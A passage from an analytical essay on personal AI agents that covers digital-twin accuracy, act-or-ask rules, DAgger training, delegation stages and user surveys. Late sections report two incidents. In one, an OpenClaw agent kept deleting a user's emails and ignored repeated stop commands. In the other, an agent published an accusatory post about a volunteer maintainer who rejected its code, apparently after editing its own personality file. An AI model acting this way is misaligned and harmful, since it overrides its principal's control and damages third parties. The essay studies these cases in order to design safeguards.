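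Park and colleagues have since repeated the analysis with Claude Opus 5.5, after removing 27 survey questions that closely resembled something in the interview. The last column below applies the formula above, with the commonest answer to each question as the generic model:

| Source of the prediction | Matches the person's answer | Share of possible gain |
|---|---|---|
| Commonest answer to each question | 59.3% | 0% |
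| Twin given demographic facts | 60.4% | 5% |
| Twin given the interview | 69.4% | 50% |
| Twin given the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% | 67% |
| The person, two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% |

Always giving the most common answer would achieve a normalised accuracy of 75%, so a figure like 85% is less impressive than it sounds. But the model did learn a lot about individuals from the interviews. When the best twins gave a different answer from the one the model gives with no information about anyone, they matched their human's answer 67% of the time.

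Some of this was simple retrieval, since the interviews stated the answer to about one survey question in ten. They gave the model a basis for inferring the answers to about four more in ten. For example, if someone mentions being a full-time student, the model can guess that she has no supervisor at work. Most of the transcript was unnecessary. Twins given a random fifth of it still scored 67.1%, and twins given a bullet-point summary scored 68.7%. A short written profile may therefore be enough to predict opinions.

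The results from the games are more worrying for a personal agent, because the games involved choices about money. On a scale from 0 to 1, the twins' predictions were off by 0.27 to 0.29 on average. Predicting the average move for everyone gave an error of 0.28, and using people's own earlier moves as the prediction gave 0.21. The two hours each person spent describing their life didn't help the model predict how much they would share with a stranger.

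### Nineteen new studies

Peng and colleagues put digital twins through a harder test. The twins were based on a panel from *Database Report* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025), in which about 2,000 people answered more than 500 questions on topics including personality, reasoning and economic preferences. In an early test, these twins had a normalised accuracy of 88%, but they were not compared with a model given only demographic facts.

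For the new test, the researchers invited the panel back for 19 previously unpublished studies. They preregistered all of them, committing in advance to the 164 outcomes they would measure, such as whether a person would share a certain article, apply for a certain job or accept an algorithm's role in hiring. 1,784 people took part, and GPT-4.1 answered as each of them.

Most answers were on numerical scales, so the researchers gave partial credit for near misses:

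$$\text{accuracy} = 1 - \frac{|\text{twin's answer} - \text{person's answer}|}{\text{range of the scale}}.$$

A twin that answers 6 when the person it models answered 5 on a seven-point scale scores 0.83. Even random answers score 0.63, so a fairly high score can reflect a poor match.

| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random answers, no model) | 0.629 | 0.001 |
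| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| More than 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |

The 500 answers raised accuracy by 0.002 over the demographic facts, which is not statistically significant. The correlation improved more clearly, which can happen even when accuracy doesn't improve. For example, suppose two people with the same demographics rate their feeling of lacking control at 2 and 4 out of 7. A model that knows only their demographics predicts 3 for both, while a model with all their answers predicts 3 and 5. Both models are off by one point for each person, but the second puts the two people in the right order. That order is useful to a company deciding which customers to contact, but not to a personal agent, which serves only one person.

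One of the five patterns the researchers found in the errors was that the twins were too alike, with less varied answers than the humans on 154 of the 164 outcomes. On average, their answers were closer to those of the model given no information about anyone than to those of the people they were imitating. The twins also stereotyped. Their answers were closest of all to those of the twins built from demographic facts alone, so a twin might answer, in the words of Scimex's *AI 'digital twins' are just 'funhouse mirrors'*, as "an average 'woman' rather than an individual woman". They were most accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate politics.

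The other two patterns are that the twins were more trusting and more rational than their humans. They expressed more faith in other people and in technology, and found targeted advertising less intrusive, for example. They also answered factual questions perfectly and avoided common errors of judgement. A twin of the woman who bets every Saturday might decline to place her bets because the odds are poor.

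The twins departed from this rationality in a well-known experiment on default options, where they stuck with the default just as people do. In a new experiment on the same effect, they didn't. In the well-known experiment, they were probably repeating the published result, which would have been in the model's training data. A twin can therefore look human on a famous test without having predicted anything about the person it models.

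### How both results can hold

Park and colleagues' high correlations come mostly from comparing a person's five personality scores with their twin's five scores, one person at a time. A model can do well on this measure by giving every twin the same typical profile. If nearly everybody is more agreeable than neurotic, for example, a profile with that pattern will correlate well with most people's scores. Peng and colleagues instead compared people with each other on one question at a time, so giving every twin the typical answer would not improve the result.

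Park and colleagues' supplementary analysis calculates both for the same interview-based twins:

| | Within each person | Across people |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits: twins | 0.83 | 0.56 |
| Personality traits: people's own retest | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| Economic games: twins | 0.48 | 0.11 |
| Economic games: people's own retest | 0.90 | 0.44 |

On the games, the same twins look moderately good by one calculation and nearly useless by the other.

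The questions also differed. The General Social Survey asks about religion, work and politics, which come up when people tell their life story. Peng and colleagues asked about topics that the 500 earlier answers barely covered. They checked this by training a conventional statistical model on up to 650 people's real answers to each new question, together with all the panel's data on those people. Even this model's correlation stayed below 0.29. The twins' correlation of 0.20 was therefore low partly because the data contained little that would help predict the answers.

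A better language model alone doesn't seem to close the gap. Peng and colleagues also tested GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and a version of GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on the panel's data, and no variant they tried had a correlation above 0.23. With interviews alone, Claude Opus 5.5 did only slightly better on the General Social Survey than GPT-4o had, though on a slightly different set of questions.

For a personal agent, the calculation within each person is more relevant than one that compares people, because the user wants the agent to get her own decisions right. A general assistant would also get many of those decisions right, so the useful comparison is between the agent and a general assistant on the same decisions.

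### Predictions that stay near the average

In *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026) gave four models the Facebook posts of 125 people and had them answer a personality questionnaire as each person. On openness to experience, scored from 1 to 5, GPT-4 was off by 0.50 on average, compared with 0.68 for scores drawn at random from the general population. But two much smaller models that saw no posts were off by only 0.47, so GPT-4's advantage over random scores may not have come from the posts.

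The average error also hid large differences between users. GPT-4's error was about 0.2 for the most open quarter of users and 1.1 for the least open quarter. Most of these users scored high on openness, so a model that assumes everyone is open-minded will have a low average error even though it is wrong about those who aren't. Giving the models more text did not reliably reduce the error. The models were old and three of the four were small, so current ones may do better. Still, the study shows why a low average error is weak evidence that an agent will serve an unusual user well.

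Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, tested newer models, including DeepSeek V4-Flash, and found the same pull towards the middle. On one set of 17 tasks, twins were 68–72% accurate, but most correlations across people were below 0.30, and in about half of the tasks they were no better than chance. The twins overestimated low answers and underestimated high ones. They also chose the sensible option more often than people do. In one scenario about vaccinating a child, about 45% of people typically refuse, but the refusal rate was under 10% for the five models whose figures the study gives.

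Giving the twins the date, or information about the pandemic at the time, barely changed their predictions. Similarly, a personal agent that has information about its user's recent job loss may still predict the choices she would have made a year ago.

Zhang and Ma also compared what twins wrote with what people wrote. In English, twins given detailed information about a person matched the content of that person's writing more closely than twins given only demographic facts, but the detail did little to improve the match in style. People mentioned more specific names, places and dates than any twin did. The result for style fits the evidence from literary imitation, where prompting captured style poorly and fine-tuning captured it well.

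### Narrowing the gap

The relevance of the information an agent receives matters more than the amount. In Zhang and Ma's study, twins given only the facts most closely related to personality predicted it almost as well as twins given everything. In Park and colleagues' study, interviews best predicted people's background, work and religion, surveys best predicted their attitudes, and combining the two added about three points over either alone. A developer who wants an agent to handle money should therefore collect evidence about money, ideally including the user's actual spending.

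Fine-tuning can improve accuracy a little more. Park and colleagues trained an open model with 27 billion parameters on the interviews and survey answers, and it matched people 75.2% of the time, compared with 72.8% for the best prompted twins. That closes about a third of the gap between those twins and people's own consistency. The training included other participants' answers to the same questions. A company with many users could collect such answers for common decisions, but not for a decision that only one user faces. In the economic games, the fine-tuned model reduced its error by giving nearly everyone the same answer.

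Another approach corrects the model's answers afterwards without changing the model. *SYN-DIGITS* learns how the twins' answers to different questions are related, then uses real people's answers to adjust the predictions. It reports that this raised the correlation with individuals' answers by up to a relative 50%. At best, a correlation of 0.20 would rise to 0.30, which is a real improvement but still a weak basis for letting an agent decide anything important.

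### How well relatives do

People are not very good at this task either. Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2006), in *The Accuracy of Surrogate Decision Makers*, combined 16 studies in which patients said what treatment they would want in imagined medical situations and a relative or other surrogate guessed their answers. The surrogates were right 68% of the time. Surrogates the patients had chosen did no better than legally assigned next of kin.

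Discussing a patient's wishes beforehand doesn't seem to help surrogates predict them much. *Advance Directives as Acts of Communication* (Ditto, Danks and colleagues, 2001) reports a randomised trial with 401 older patients and the surrogates they had chosen, mostly spouses or children. Some patients filled in a written directive, and some also discussed it with their surrogate, but neither made the surrogates' predictions more accurate. But among patients who had never written a directive before, the discussions left the pairs feeling that the surrogate understood the patient better.

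Smucker, Houts and colleagues reported in 2000 that the most common choice among older patients predicted an individual's choice as well as that person's own surrogate did. This suggested a statistical tool, which Rid and Wendler (2014) called a patient preference predictor, for incapacitated patients whose wishes nobody knows. Researchers would survey many people about treatment, then estimate the patient's choice from characteristics such as age and sex. One objection is that a doctor using it would treat the patient as a typical member of a group, which is the stereotyping that Peng and colleagues found in twins.

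In response, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) proposed a personalised version, a language model fine-tuned on the patient's own emails, posts, medical records and past treatment choices so that its prediction rests on that patient's values. The paper reports no results from patients. The twin studies suggest that such a tool should have to predict wishes more accurately than both the patient's relatives and a guess based on the most common choice, including for patients with unusual wishes. The patients who most need the tool can't confirm its answer, so researchers would have to test it on people who can still speak for themselves and are imagining an illness they don't have, a limitation shared by the studies of surrogates.

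An agent that matches its user 73% of the time is therefore not obviously worse than her husband would be, although the questions were too different for a direct comparison. But an agent that answers forty emails a day for her has many more chances to misrepresent her than he does.

### A test one user could run

A personal agent's user can't recruit a thousand people, but she can collect many of her own decisions. The best test cases are decisions she made before the agent could influence her, such as which invitations she accepted last spring. The agent should train only on material from before the period being tested, and the test must hide anything that reveals what she chose, including the calendar entry and her reply.

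She should give the same decisions to a general assistant that knows nothing about her. If she accepts 85% of invitations, an agent that always accepts will match her 85% of the time, so the test should include plenty of the invitations she declined. It would also help if she decided 50 of the cases again without looking at her earlier decisions. If she matches herself on only 40 of them, she can't expect the agent to match her much more often.

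Suppose she is willing to delegate to an agent that matches her 90% of the time, but not to one that matches her 80% of the time. Ten decisions can't separate the two. The 80% agent has a 38% chance of getting at least nine right, which is one reason the ten votes in the Stanford class said so little about any single agent. The number she needs is

$$n = \left(\frac{1.96\sqrt{0.8 \times 0.2} + 0.84\sqrt{0.9 \times 0.1}}{0.9 - 0.8}\right)^2 \approx 108.$$

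Using 1.96 limits the chance that the weaker agent passes by luck to about 2.5%, and using 0.84 gives the stronger agent about an 80% chance of passing. She would accept an agent that matched at least 95 of the 108 decisions. At five decisions a day, she would collect them in about three weeks.

Comparing two agents takes more data. If the agents handle different decisions, she needs about 200 decisions for each agent. If they handle the same decisions, she needs about 200 in total when their mistakes are unrelated, and closer to 110 when they mostly fail on the same cases. Rare mistakes are harder to rule out. If an agent makes 100 payments without an error, its true error rate could still be as high as 3%.

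Emails need a different test, because two good replies can use different words. She could write her own reply first, then read two unlabeled drafts in random order, one from the agent and one from a general assistant, and say which she would rather send. If she picks the agent's draft about half the time, its knowledge of her isn't improving the drafts.

Once the agent is in use, she can track how much she changes its drafts. Edit distance is the smallest number of words she would have to insert, delete or replace to turn the draft into what she sent. It is easy to calculate but a poor measure of how much the meaning changed. Changing "I can meet on Friday" to "I can't meet on Friday" is one edit, while deleting "Hope you're having a wonderful week" is six, but the first change matters far more to her because she spends Fridays with her father. She should count reversed decisions separately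 from changes of wording, and leave out any drafts she sent unread.

The agent's confidence should also match its accuracy. It is calibrated if it is right on about 90% of the decisions it makes with 90% confidence. A badly calibrated agent will ask the user too rarely or too often. If it books tickets without asking whenever its confidence is 97%, but only 80% of those bookings are right and a wrong ticket costs \$100, each booking loses \$20 on average. Checking calibration requires many decisions, since even fifty at one confidence level leave a margin of error of about eight percentage points either way.

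Like accuracy, good calibration doesn't show that a model can tell people apart. If 75% of people trust their doctor, a model that gives everyone a 75% chance of doing so is perfectly calibrated. Park and colleagues' twins built from demographic facts were well calibrated, but they scored only 0.03 on a scale where 0 means no better than quoting how often each answer occurs and 1 means perfect prediction. The twins with interviews and survey answers scored 0.28.

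### When the user starts to agree with the agent

All of these tests measure the agent against the user's judgement, which the agent can change. Suppose 70% of an agent's proposals match what its user would have chosen on her own. If she sees each proposal before making up her mind, and goes along with two-thirds of the ones she wouldn't have chosen, she will approve 90% of all the proposals. The agent will appear to have passed, and if it trains on her approvals, it will also appear to be improving.

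People can endorse choices that were never theirs. In *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task* (2005), Johansson, Hall and colleagues showed people pairs of photographs and asked which face they found more attractive. They sometimes used sleight of hand to give people the face they had rejected, then asked why they had picked it. Most of the time, people didn't notice the swap and gave reasons for a choice they hadn't made. Someone skimming an agent's drafts between meetings is probably no more likely to notice a choice she wouldn't have made. So neither her approval nor her feeling that the agent understands her is good evidence that it does. In the 2001 trial, patients and surrogates could feel better understood without any gain in accuracy.

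To keep the agent's proposals from influencing the test, the software could withhold them for a random tenth of the user's decisions until she has recorded her own choice. If the agent matches 70% of these choices but she approves 90% of its proposals elsewhere, the difference comes from seeing the proposal. She may sometimes be right to change her mind, because the agent can notice a cheaper flight or a scheduling conflict that she missed.

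To test whether she approves the agent's proposals because they are good or because she defers to it, she could agree in advance that it will sometimes propose the opposite of what it predicts she wants, only on minor matters and without acting on her answer. Suppose she approves 90% of its genuine proposals and 40% of the reversed ones. Since these add up to 130%, she would have approved either proposal on at least 30% of such decisions, and the developer can't use her approval of those to judge whether the agent matches her. This method can't detect slow drift, in which she and the agent change together. To detect that, she would need to keep some decisions she made before she had the agent and periodically check whether she still agrees with them and, if not, why she changed her mind.

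## Deciding when the agent acts and when it asks

An agent that matches its user on 95% of decisions still has to work out whether each new decision is one of the other 5%. If it might be, the agent can act on its best guess or ask her. In the earlier flight example, the agent did better to ask when it was 70% sure which flight its user wanted, and to book when it was 97% sure. It can compare acting with asking in the same way for any decision.

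### When a question is worth its cost

Let $p$ be the probability that the agent's best guess is right, $L$ the loss if it is wrong, and $c$ the cost of a question, which is mostly the user's attention. Acting loses $(1-p)L$ on average. Asking loses $c$, provided her answer settles the matter. The agent should therefore ask when

$$(1-p)L > c, \qquad\text{or equivalently}\qquad p < 1-\frac{c}{L}.$$

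If a question costs \$2, an agent that could make a \$200 mistake should ask whenever it is less than 99% sure. For a \$5 mistake it should ask only when it is less than 60% sure, and for a \$1 mistake it should never ask. If a developer sets one confidence threshold for every task, say 90%, the agent will ask too often when a mistake would be small and too rarely when it would be large.

*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), by the computer scientist Eric Horvitz, uses expected utility to decide when a program should interrupt its user. His program LookOut read a user's email and decided whether to help schedule a meeting. Horvitz assigned a utility to each of four outcomes, depending on whether the program acted and whether the user wanted help. He then added the option of asking the user. As the probability that the user wants help rises, the best choice moves from doing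 nothing, to asking, to acting. Doing nothing is often the safest choice for a personal agent too, because many emails can wait until tomorrow.

The cost of a question depends on when the agent asks it. *Attention-Sensitive Alerting*, first published in 1999, averages the cost over what the user might be doing:

$$c = \sum_j P(F_j)\,C(F_j),$$

where $F_j$ is a state of attention and $C(F_j)$ is the cost of interrupting her in it. If there is a 75% chance that she is free, when a question costs \$1, and a 25% chance that she is in a meeting, when it costs \$5, the average is \$2. An agent that waits for the meeting to end pays only \$1, and can then afford to ask about a \$200 mistake at anything below 99.5%. People also differ. *Intelligent Notification Systems* (2017) describes a survey of phone users whose results suggest that one person may not mind interruptions at work while another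 finds them very disruptive. The agent has to learn $c$ for its own user, as it learns her other preferences.

An answer is worth more if the agent can use it again. Suppose the agent is 90% sure that a user wants the faster delivery slot for her weekly groceries, a wrong guess wastes \$5, and interrupting her to ask costs the equivalent of \$2. The expected loss this week is only 50 cents, which doesn't justify asking. But if she is unlikely to notice the waste, repeating the guess every week for a year has an expected loss of \$26, so the agent should ask now and remember the answer. This is one reason to expect more questions in the first few weeks. Gwern's goal is "not zero interruptions but zero *wasted* interruptions", and he regards an agent that never asks as untrustworthy.

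Like cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, the rule assumes the user knows the answer. If she gives a wrong answer with probability $e$, asking reduces the expected loss by only $(1-p-e)L$. An agent that is 98% sure gains nothing by consulting a user who is wrong 2% of the time, however much is at stake.

### Training on corrections

Each answer can also become training data. Gwern relies here on DAgger (dataset aggregation), a method that *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) introduced to fix a weakness of plain imitation.

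Plain imitation trains an agent only on situations its user got into. A careful user never double-books her Friday evenings, so her archive has no examples of how she would fix a double booking. If the agent double-books her once, it is in a situation it has never seen, and further mistakes become more likely. If the agent's error rate on the archive is $\varepsilon$ and a task has $T$ steps, the expected number of mistakes can reach $T^2\varepsilon$. With a 1% error rate and 20 steps, that is 4 mistakes, compared with 0.2 if errors did not compound.

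DAgger collects corrections in the situations the agent itself reaches. The agent first trains on records of what its principal did. It then attempts the task, and the principal says what she would have done at each point. The developer adds these answers to the earlier records, trains the agent on all of them, and repeats the process.

Ross and colleagues tried this in a racing game whose track floats in space. A program trained only on a human player's laps kept falling off, and more laps didn't help, because the laps were all alike and rarely showed it how to recover. With DAgger, the program stopped falling off after 15 rounds of one lap each. In *Super Mario Bros.*, where the expert was a planning program, plain imitation often left Mario stuck against an obstacle. The expert always jumped well before reaching one, so the imitator had no examples of getting free.

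The method comes with a guarantee. After enough rounds, at least one of the policies it has trained (a policy is a way of choosing actions) satisfies

$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + uT\varepsilon_N + O(1).$$

Here $J(\hat\pi)$ is the total cost of the agent's choices over the task, and $J(\pi^*)$ is the cost of the principal's own choices. $\varepsilon_N$ is the error rate of the best single policy the model can represent, over the situations that came up in $N$ rounds of training. $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the cost if the principal takes over immediately afterwards, and $O(1)$ is a remainder that does not grow with the length of the task. When $u$ is small, the cost of mistakes grows in proportion to $T$ rather than $T^2$.

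The guarantee is limited by what the model can represent. If no setting of its weights reproduces the user's judgement about family quarrels, $\varepsilon_N$ stays high no matter how many corrections she gives. As in the bettor's case, the bound also assumes that the user's answers are correct.

Discussions of personal agents pay too little attention to the factor $u$. It is small when the principal can correct a mistake in a few steps, as she can with a badly worded draft. When she can't, as with a message already sent, $u$ can be as large as $T$. The guarantee is then no better than the one for plain imitation, and these are the mistakes that matter most. The proof also assumes that the loss function is strongly convex (bowl-shaped), and a language model's training loss is not. DAgger is a sensible procedure for a personal agent, but it has no proven error rate in that setting, and Gwern's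 figure of more than 99% autonomy does not follow from it.

It also requires a lot of labeling from the principal. Each lap of the racing game produced about 1,000 situations for the expert to label, and few people would do that much for their email. A practical agent would have to ask about only a few of its actions, so it would need to identify the ones likely to be wrong.

### A thousand actions a day

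An agent that takes 1,000 actions a day and gets 99% of them right makes ten mistakes a day. The better the agent is at picking out its doubtful decisions, the less work it takes to prevent these mistakes.

Two agents with that record can both be calibrated even if one reports 99% confidence in every decision and the other reports 99.9% confidence in 950 decisions and 82% in the remaining 50. The second agent's user can prevent nine of the ten mistakes by answering 50 questions, at a cost of \$100. The first agent's user would have to answer about 900 questions, at a cost of \$1,800, to prevent as many.

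Gwern hopes that an agent will eventually ask its user only a few hard questions a day. Five questions can prevent at most five mistakes, unless one answer settles several decisions. If the second agent asked about five of its 50 doubtful decisions, it would prevent about one mistake. An agent that asks so rarely must therefore be much more than 99% reliable, or nearly all its mistakes must do little harm.

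An overconfident agent will act when it should ask, as in the earlier ticket-booking example. To be reasonably sure that an agent's error rate is below 1%, a user needs to see about 300 decisions without a mistake. Gwern expects larger models to be better calibrated, and would also treat disagreement among several models as a sign of doubt. That seems worth trying, but Gwern offers no measurements for one person's decisions, and models trained on the same archive can all make the same mistake.

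### Stages of delegation

Wu and colleagues describe four stages through which a user might hand over more responsibility:

| Stage | What the agent does | What the user does |
|---|---|---|
| L0, human-for-the-loop | Automates fragments of a task | Does the rest and makes the decisions |
| L1, human-in-the-loop | Carries out longer tasks | Steers the main decisions and checks the results |
| L2, human-on-the-loop | Makes routine decisions too | Steps in at a few checkpoints |
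| L3, human-out-of-the-loop | Runs a whole area of activity | Audits afterwards, settles disputes and changes the rules |

One agent can be at different stages in different areas, for example L3 for groceries and L1 for letters to a landlord, and the user can take authority back at any stage. Wu and colleagues place current products, including OpenAI's dots and Meta's Muse, between L1 and L2. They also point out that some decisions aren't the user's to delegate. If engineers find a serious defect, a project manager's agent could postpone an internal launch, but it couldn't revise a promise that the sales team made to a customer.

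The stages are useful terms, but they are too coarse to determine when an agent should act and when it should ask. Each stage covers a whole area, and some mistakes within an area are worse than others. An agent with full control of the groceries should still ask before it orders \$900 of wine. Wu and colleagues also don't say how reliable an agent must be before its user moves it up a stage.

They do propose a score for comparing agents, the Agentic Oversight Index:

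$$\mathrm{AOI} = \tanh\!\left(\frac{V-C}{s}\right) - \lambda P.$$

$V$ is the value the agent delivers, $C$ is what it costs to run, and $s$ is a reference amount for the type of task. The function $\tanh$ keeps the result between −1 and 1. $P$ is the work of overseeing the agent divided by the work of doing the job without it, and $\lambda$ sets how heavily $P$ counts. In the version Wu and colleagues work out, oversight includes how often the user steps in, how long she spends, how hard the decisions are, and the burden of answering for the results.

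They publish no scores, so the figures below are invented. Two agents handle email that would take their user five hours a week, with $s$ at \$100:

| | Cautious agent | Bold agent |
|---|---|---|
| Value minus running cost | \$120 | \$100 |
| Time spent on oversight | 1 hour | 6 minutes |
| $P$ | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| Score if $\lambda = 0.5$ | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Score if $\lambda = 0.2$ | 0.79 | 0.76 |

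Whether the bold agent wins depends on which of the two values $\lambda$ takes. That is tolerable if each user chooses her own $\lambda$, but a company could choose the value that suits its product.

A worse fault is that the score barely distinguishes large losses from disasters. The $\tanh$ limits the penalty for damage, so an agent that loses \$1,000 a week scores −1.00 before any penalty for oversight, and so does one that loses \$100,000. Wu and colleagues put no limit on the penalty for oversight, so that an agent can't hide an enormous workload. With $\lambda$ at 0.5, a cautious agent that took 18 hours a week to supervise would therefore also score about −1, though few users would consider those hours as bad as losing \$100,000.

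A user can also improve her agent's score by no longer reading what she approves, because her oversight falls at once while the damage may take months to appear in $V$. And $P$ counts all involvement as a burden, even an hour she enjoys spending on a letter to a friend.

### What users want and what they meet

People seem to value some of that involvement. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 289 American adults who had used AI before. Each rated nine tasks from a pool of 45, one from each of nine areas of life. If an AI system could do the whole task, people wanted it to do all of it in 15% of cases, none of it in 16%, and something in between in the rest. They were most keen to hand over communication, where 25% of answers favored complete automation, and least keen to hand over mental health and emotional support, where 32% favored none.

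Respondents were split on personal finance, which had the third-highest share of answers for complete automation and the second-highest share for no automation, so no single default would suit most users. Across all areas, people wanted more automation where they trusted the agent, had used AI for the task before or expected to save money. They wanted less where they feared that life would become less fulfilling. Concern about privacy made no measurable difference once the researchers had accounted for the other factors.

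Wheeler and colleagues stress that people want the agent to do the work while they keep the final say, but the evidence that this is a general wish is limited. One respondent wanted an agent to find appointment times but get approval before confirming any. Respondents explicitly reserved review, approval or a final decision for themselves in only 9% of 2,156 descriptions of how an agent should do a task, though the survey question was not directly about approval. They asked for help or collaboration in two-thirds of the descriptions, which is compatible with many arrangements. The tasks were also hypothetical, and people may feel differently after a month of answering an agent's questions.

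In *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use*, Ma, Yang and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5 mini to label 73,093 Reddit posts by people who had used the agent OpenClaw or tried to. The model recorded what mattered to each poster and whether they got it. Posters got what they wanted in 68% of posts about whether the agent completed its tasks, but in only 29% of posts about the effort of supervising it. The second figure is low partly because people mostly mention effort when it annoys them. But posts about approval settings and other points where a user can intervene were as positive as those about task completion, so OpenClaw's users don't seem to dislike control as such.

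Ma and colleagues explain the difference by separating three kinds of oversight. A gate is a limit the user sets once, such as one user's rule that nothing goes out without a human involved. A record lets the user check the work afterwards. A request needs an answer while the agent is working. People complained about requests. One user's agent kept asking permission to do things the user had already told it to do. Another user ran OpenClaw on a machine without a screen, where the approval boxes never appeared.

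### The lost instruction

In February 2026, Summer Yue, Meta's director of "superintelligence alignment and safety research" according to Fortune (2026), asked an OpenClaw agent to go through her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete. She told it to do nothing until she approved. This had worked well on a small test inbox. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) reproduced her account and described her screenshot of the conversation.

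Her real inbox was much larger. According to Yue, it filled the context window and triggered compaction, in which the software replaces earlier text with a shorter summary, and the summary left out her instruction. The agent began to trash everything older than February 15 that wasn't on a keep list. At 6:00 pm Yue asked it what it was doing. Over the next three minutes she told it to stop three times, but it carried on. She couldn't halt it from her phone, so she ran to the computer that hosted it. An AI-written summary in the OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) puts the loss at hundreds of emails.

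Yue blamed compaction, but that may not be the whole explanation. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that she told another user she had removed every "be proactive" instruction she could find in the agent's files, but might have missed one. A lost instruction also doesn't explain why the agent ignored the new ones.

The agent would still have deleted her emails if it had applied the act-or-ask rule to its own actions. Once the instruction was gone, it had little reason to doubt that she wanted them deleted, so its $p$ would have been high. The test inbox gave false reassurance because it never grew large enough to put the agent in the situation where it failed, which is the problem DAgger addresses.

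### The attack on a volunteer

Scott Shambaugh helps maintain matplotlib, a Python charting library. In the same month, an OpenClaw agent calling itself MJ Rathbun submitted a small change to the code, and Shambaugh rejected it. The project requires a human to take part in new contributions, and Shambaugh explains in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026) that he had set this task aside for beginners to learn from. Willison reported that the agent answered with a link to a blog post it had written accusing Shambaugh of prejudice. The post was about 1,100 words long. About a quarter of the online comments Shambaugh saw took the agent's side.

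The agent's operator later came forward anonymously and called the project a social experiment. In a statement that Shambaugh published, the operator described giving the agent its own accounts, telling it to find and fix bugs in scientific software, and mostly sending it messages of five to ten words. When the agent reported comments on its work, the operator said they usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before it went online, but left the agent running for six days afterwards.

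A text file set the agent's personality, with instructions to have strong opinions and not to stand down, but also not to be "an asshole". The agent could edit the file, and the operator didn't know when some of the more combative lines had appeared. Nobody has verified any of this. Shambaugh found from public records that the agent posted the attack eight hours into 59 hours of continuous activity, which suggests it was running by itself. He estimates a 75% chance that it wrote the post without direction, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5% chance that a human wrote it or prompted it by hand in a chat.

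If the operator's account is true, the operator had instructed the agent never to ask. The act-or-ask rule might even have agreed, because an anonymous operator had almost nothing to lose. The loss fell on Shambaugh. An agent that acts in public therefore needs a version that counts other people's losses:

$$(1-p)(L_{\text{user}} + L_{\text{others}}) > c.$$

If the agent is 95% sure that a post is fair, and an unfair one would do \$5,000 of harm to its subject, the expected harm of posting without asking is \$250. That easily justifies asking the user a question that costs \$2, even if none of the harm reaches the user.

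### Safeguards outside the model

| Safeguard | Yue's inbox | The post about Shambaugh |
|---|---|---|
| Approval that the software enforces | Would have stopped the first deletion | Would have held the post back, but helped only if the operator read it |
| Reversible actions | Would have let her restore the emails | Could take the post down, but readers would still remember it |
| Limits on spending or volume | A cap on deletions would have contained the damage | No help, since one post was enough |
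| Logs | Would have listed what to restore | Helped Shambaugh reconstruct events afterwards |

Yue had an approval rule, but it existed only as text in the context window, where the software could delete it. If the mail program had blocked every deletion until she confirmed it, that would have worked whatever was in the agent's context. The same check would work equally well against prompt injection. Read-only access to the inbox would have been even simpler, since she had asked only for suggestions. The stop command should also shut down the program directly, rather than being sent to the model as another message to interpret.

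Reversibility lowers $L$, so an agent can act with fewer questions. The commands in Yue's screenshot refer to trashing messages, and Gmail normally keeps trashed messages for 30 days, so she may have been able to recover hers. A post about a named person is much harder to take back. The agent would lose nothing by holding such a post for a day before publishing it, and its operator would have time to review it.

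A spending limit would have made no difference in either case, but it would have helped the OpenClaw user in Ma and colleagues' study who was unknowingly paying for 48 automatic schedule checks a day. Wu and colleagues propose adding insurance for the remaining losses, but accept that money can't undo every harm.

Enforced approval is the best of these safeguards against the attack on Shambaugh, but it is still weak. An operator who tells an agent not to ask may well approve whatever it submits, and requiring approval would not have prevented the attack if the operator ordered it.

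### When approval becomes a reflex

Conscientious users stop reading approval requests too. Gwern imagines a near-future programmer mindlessly pressing Enter for hours in a coding agent's window, and warns that simply urging people to stay in the loop leads to rubber-stamping. The OpenClaw posts show that repeated requests annoy people, but they don't show how often people approve requests without reading them.

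The act-or-ask rule also applies to the user's reading, which helps explain why she approves requests without reading them carefully. If 99% of an agent's requests are fine and a typical mistake costs \$5, careful reading saves her 5 cents per request on average, so she is right to stop. But a request to delete 400 emails may appear in the same box with the same button, and she may approve it just as quickly.

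Extra questions can therefore make an agent less safe. Suppose it asks about five serious matters a day and its user reads all five. The developer then adds 95 requests about trivial matters, and she begins to read only one request in five. Four-fifths of the serious mistakes now get through. If she catches a fraction $r$ of the mistakes put to her, a question is worth asking only when

$$r(1-p)L > c.$$

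When $r$ is 0.2, the threshold for a \$200 mistake falls from 99% to 95%. An agent that is 97% sure now gains nothing by asking, yet acting still loses \$6 on average. The developer has to reduce that loss another way, such as by making the action reversible.

Approving requests without reading them also spoils the training data, because each careless approval of a bad action becomes an example of what the user wants. The agent grows more confident in the mistake, and once its confidence passes the threshold for acting alone, it stops asking.

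Developers can replace many requests with limits the user sets in advance. A user could decide once that the agent may delete newsletters more than a year old and nothing else. The agent could list low-stakes actions for her to skim in the evening, with a button to undo each one. It would then interrupt her only for actions that are both high-stakes and hard to reverse, and those requests should look different from the rest. "Delete 412 emails, including 9 from your sister" is harder to approve without thinking than "Allow this action?"

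## Bargaining and voting for the user

Much of what a user wants requires other people's agreement, so her agent has to deal with them or their agents. In *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, Krier argues that agents could make bargaining so easy that people would settle by agreement many conflicts that governments now settle by rule. Krier leads a policy team at Google DeepMind but wrote the essay in a personal capacity. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) are more cautious in *The Coasean Singularity?*. They expect agents to cut the cost of searching and negotiating, but consider it an open question whether people will end up better off.

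### The cost of reaching an agreement

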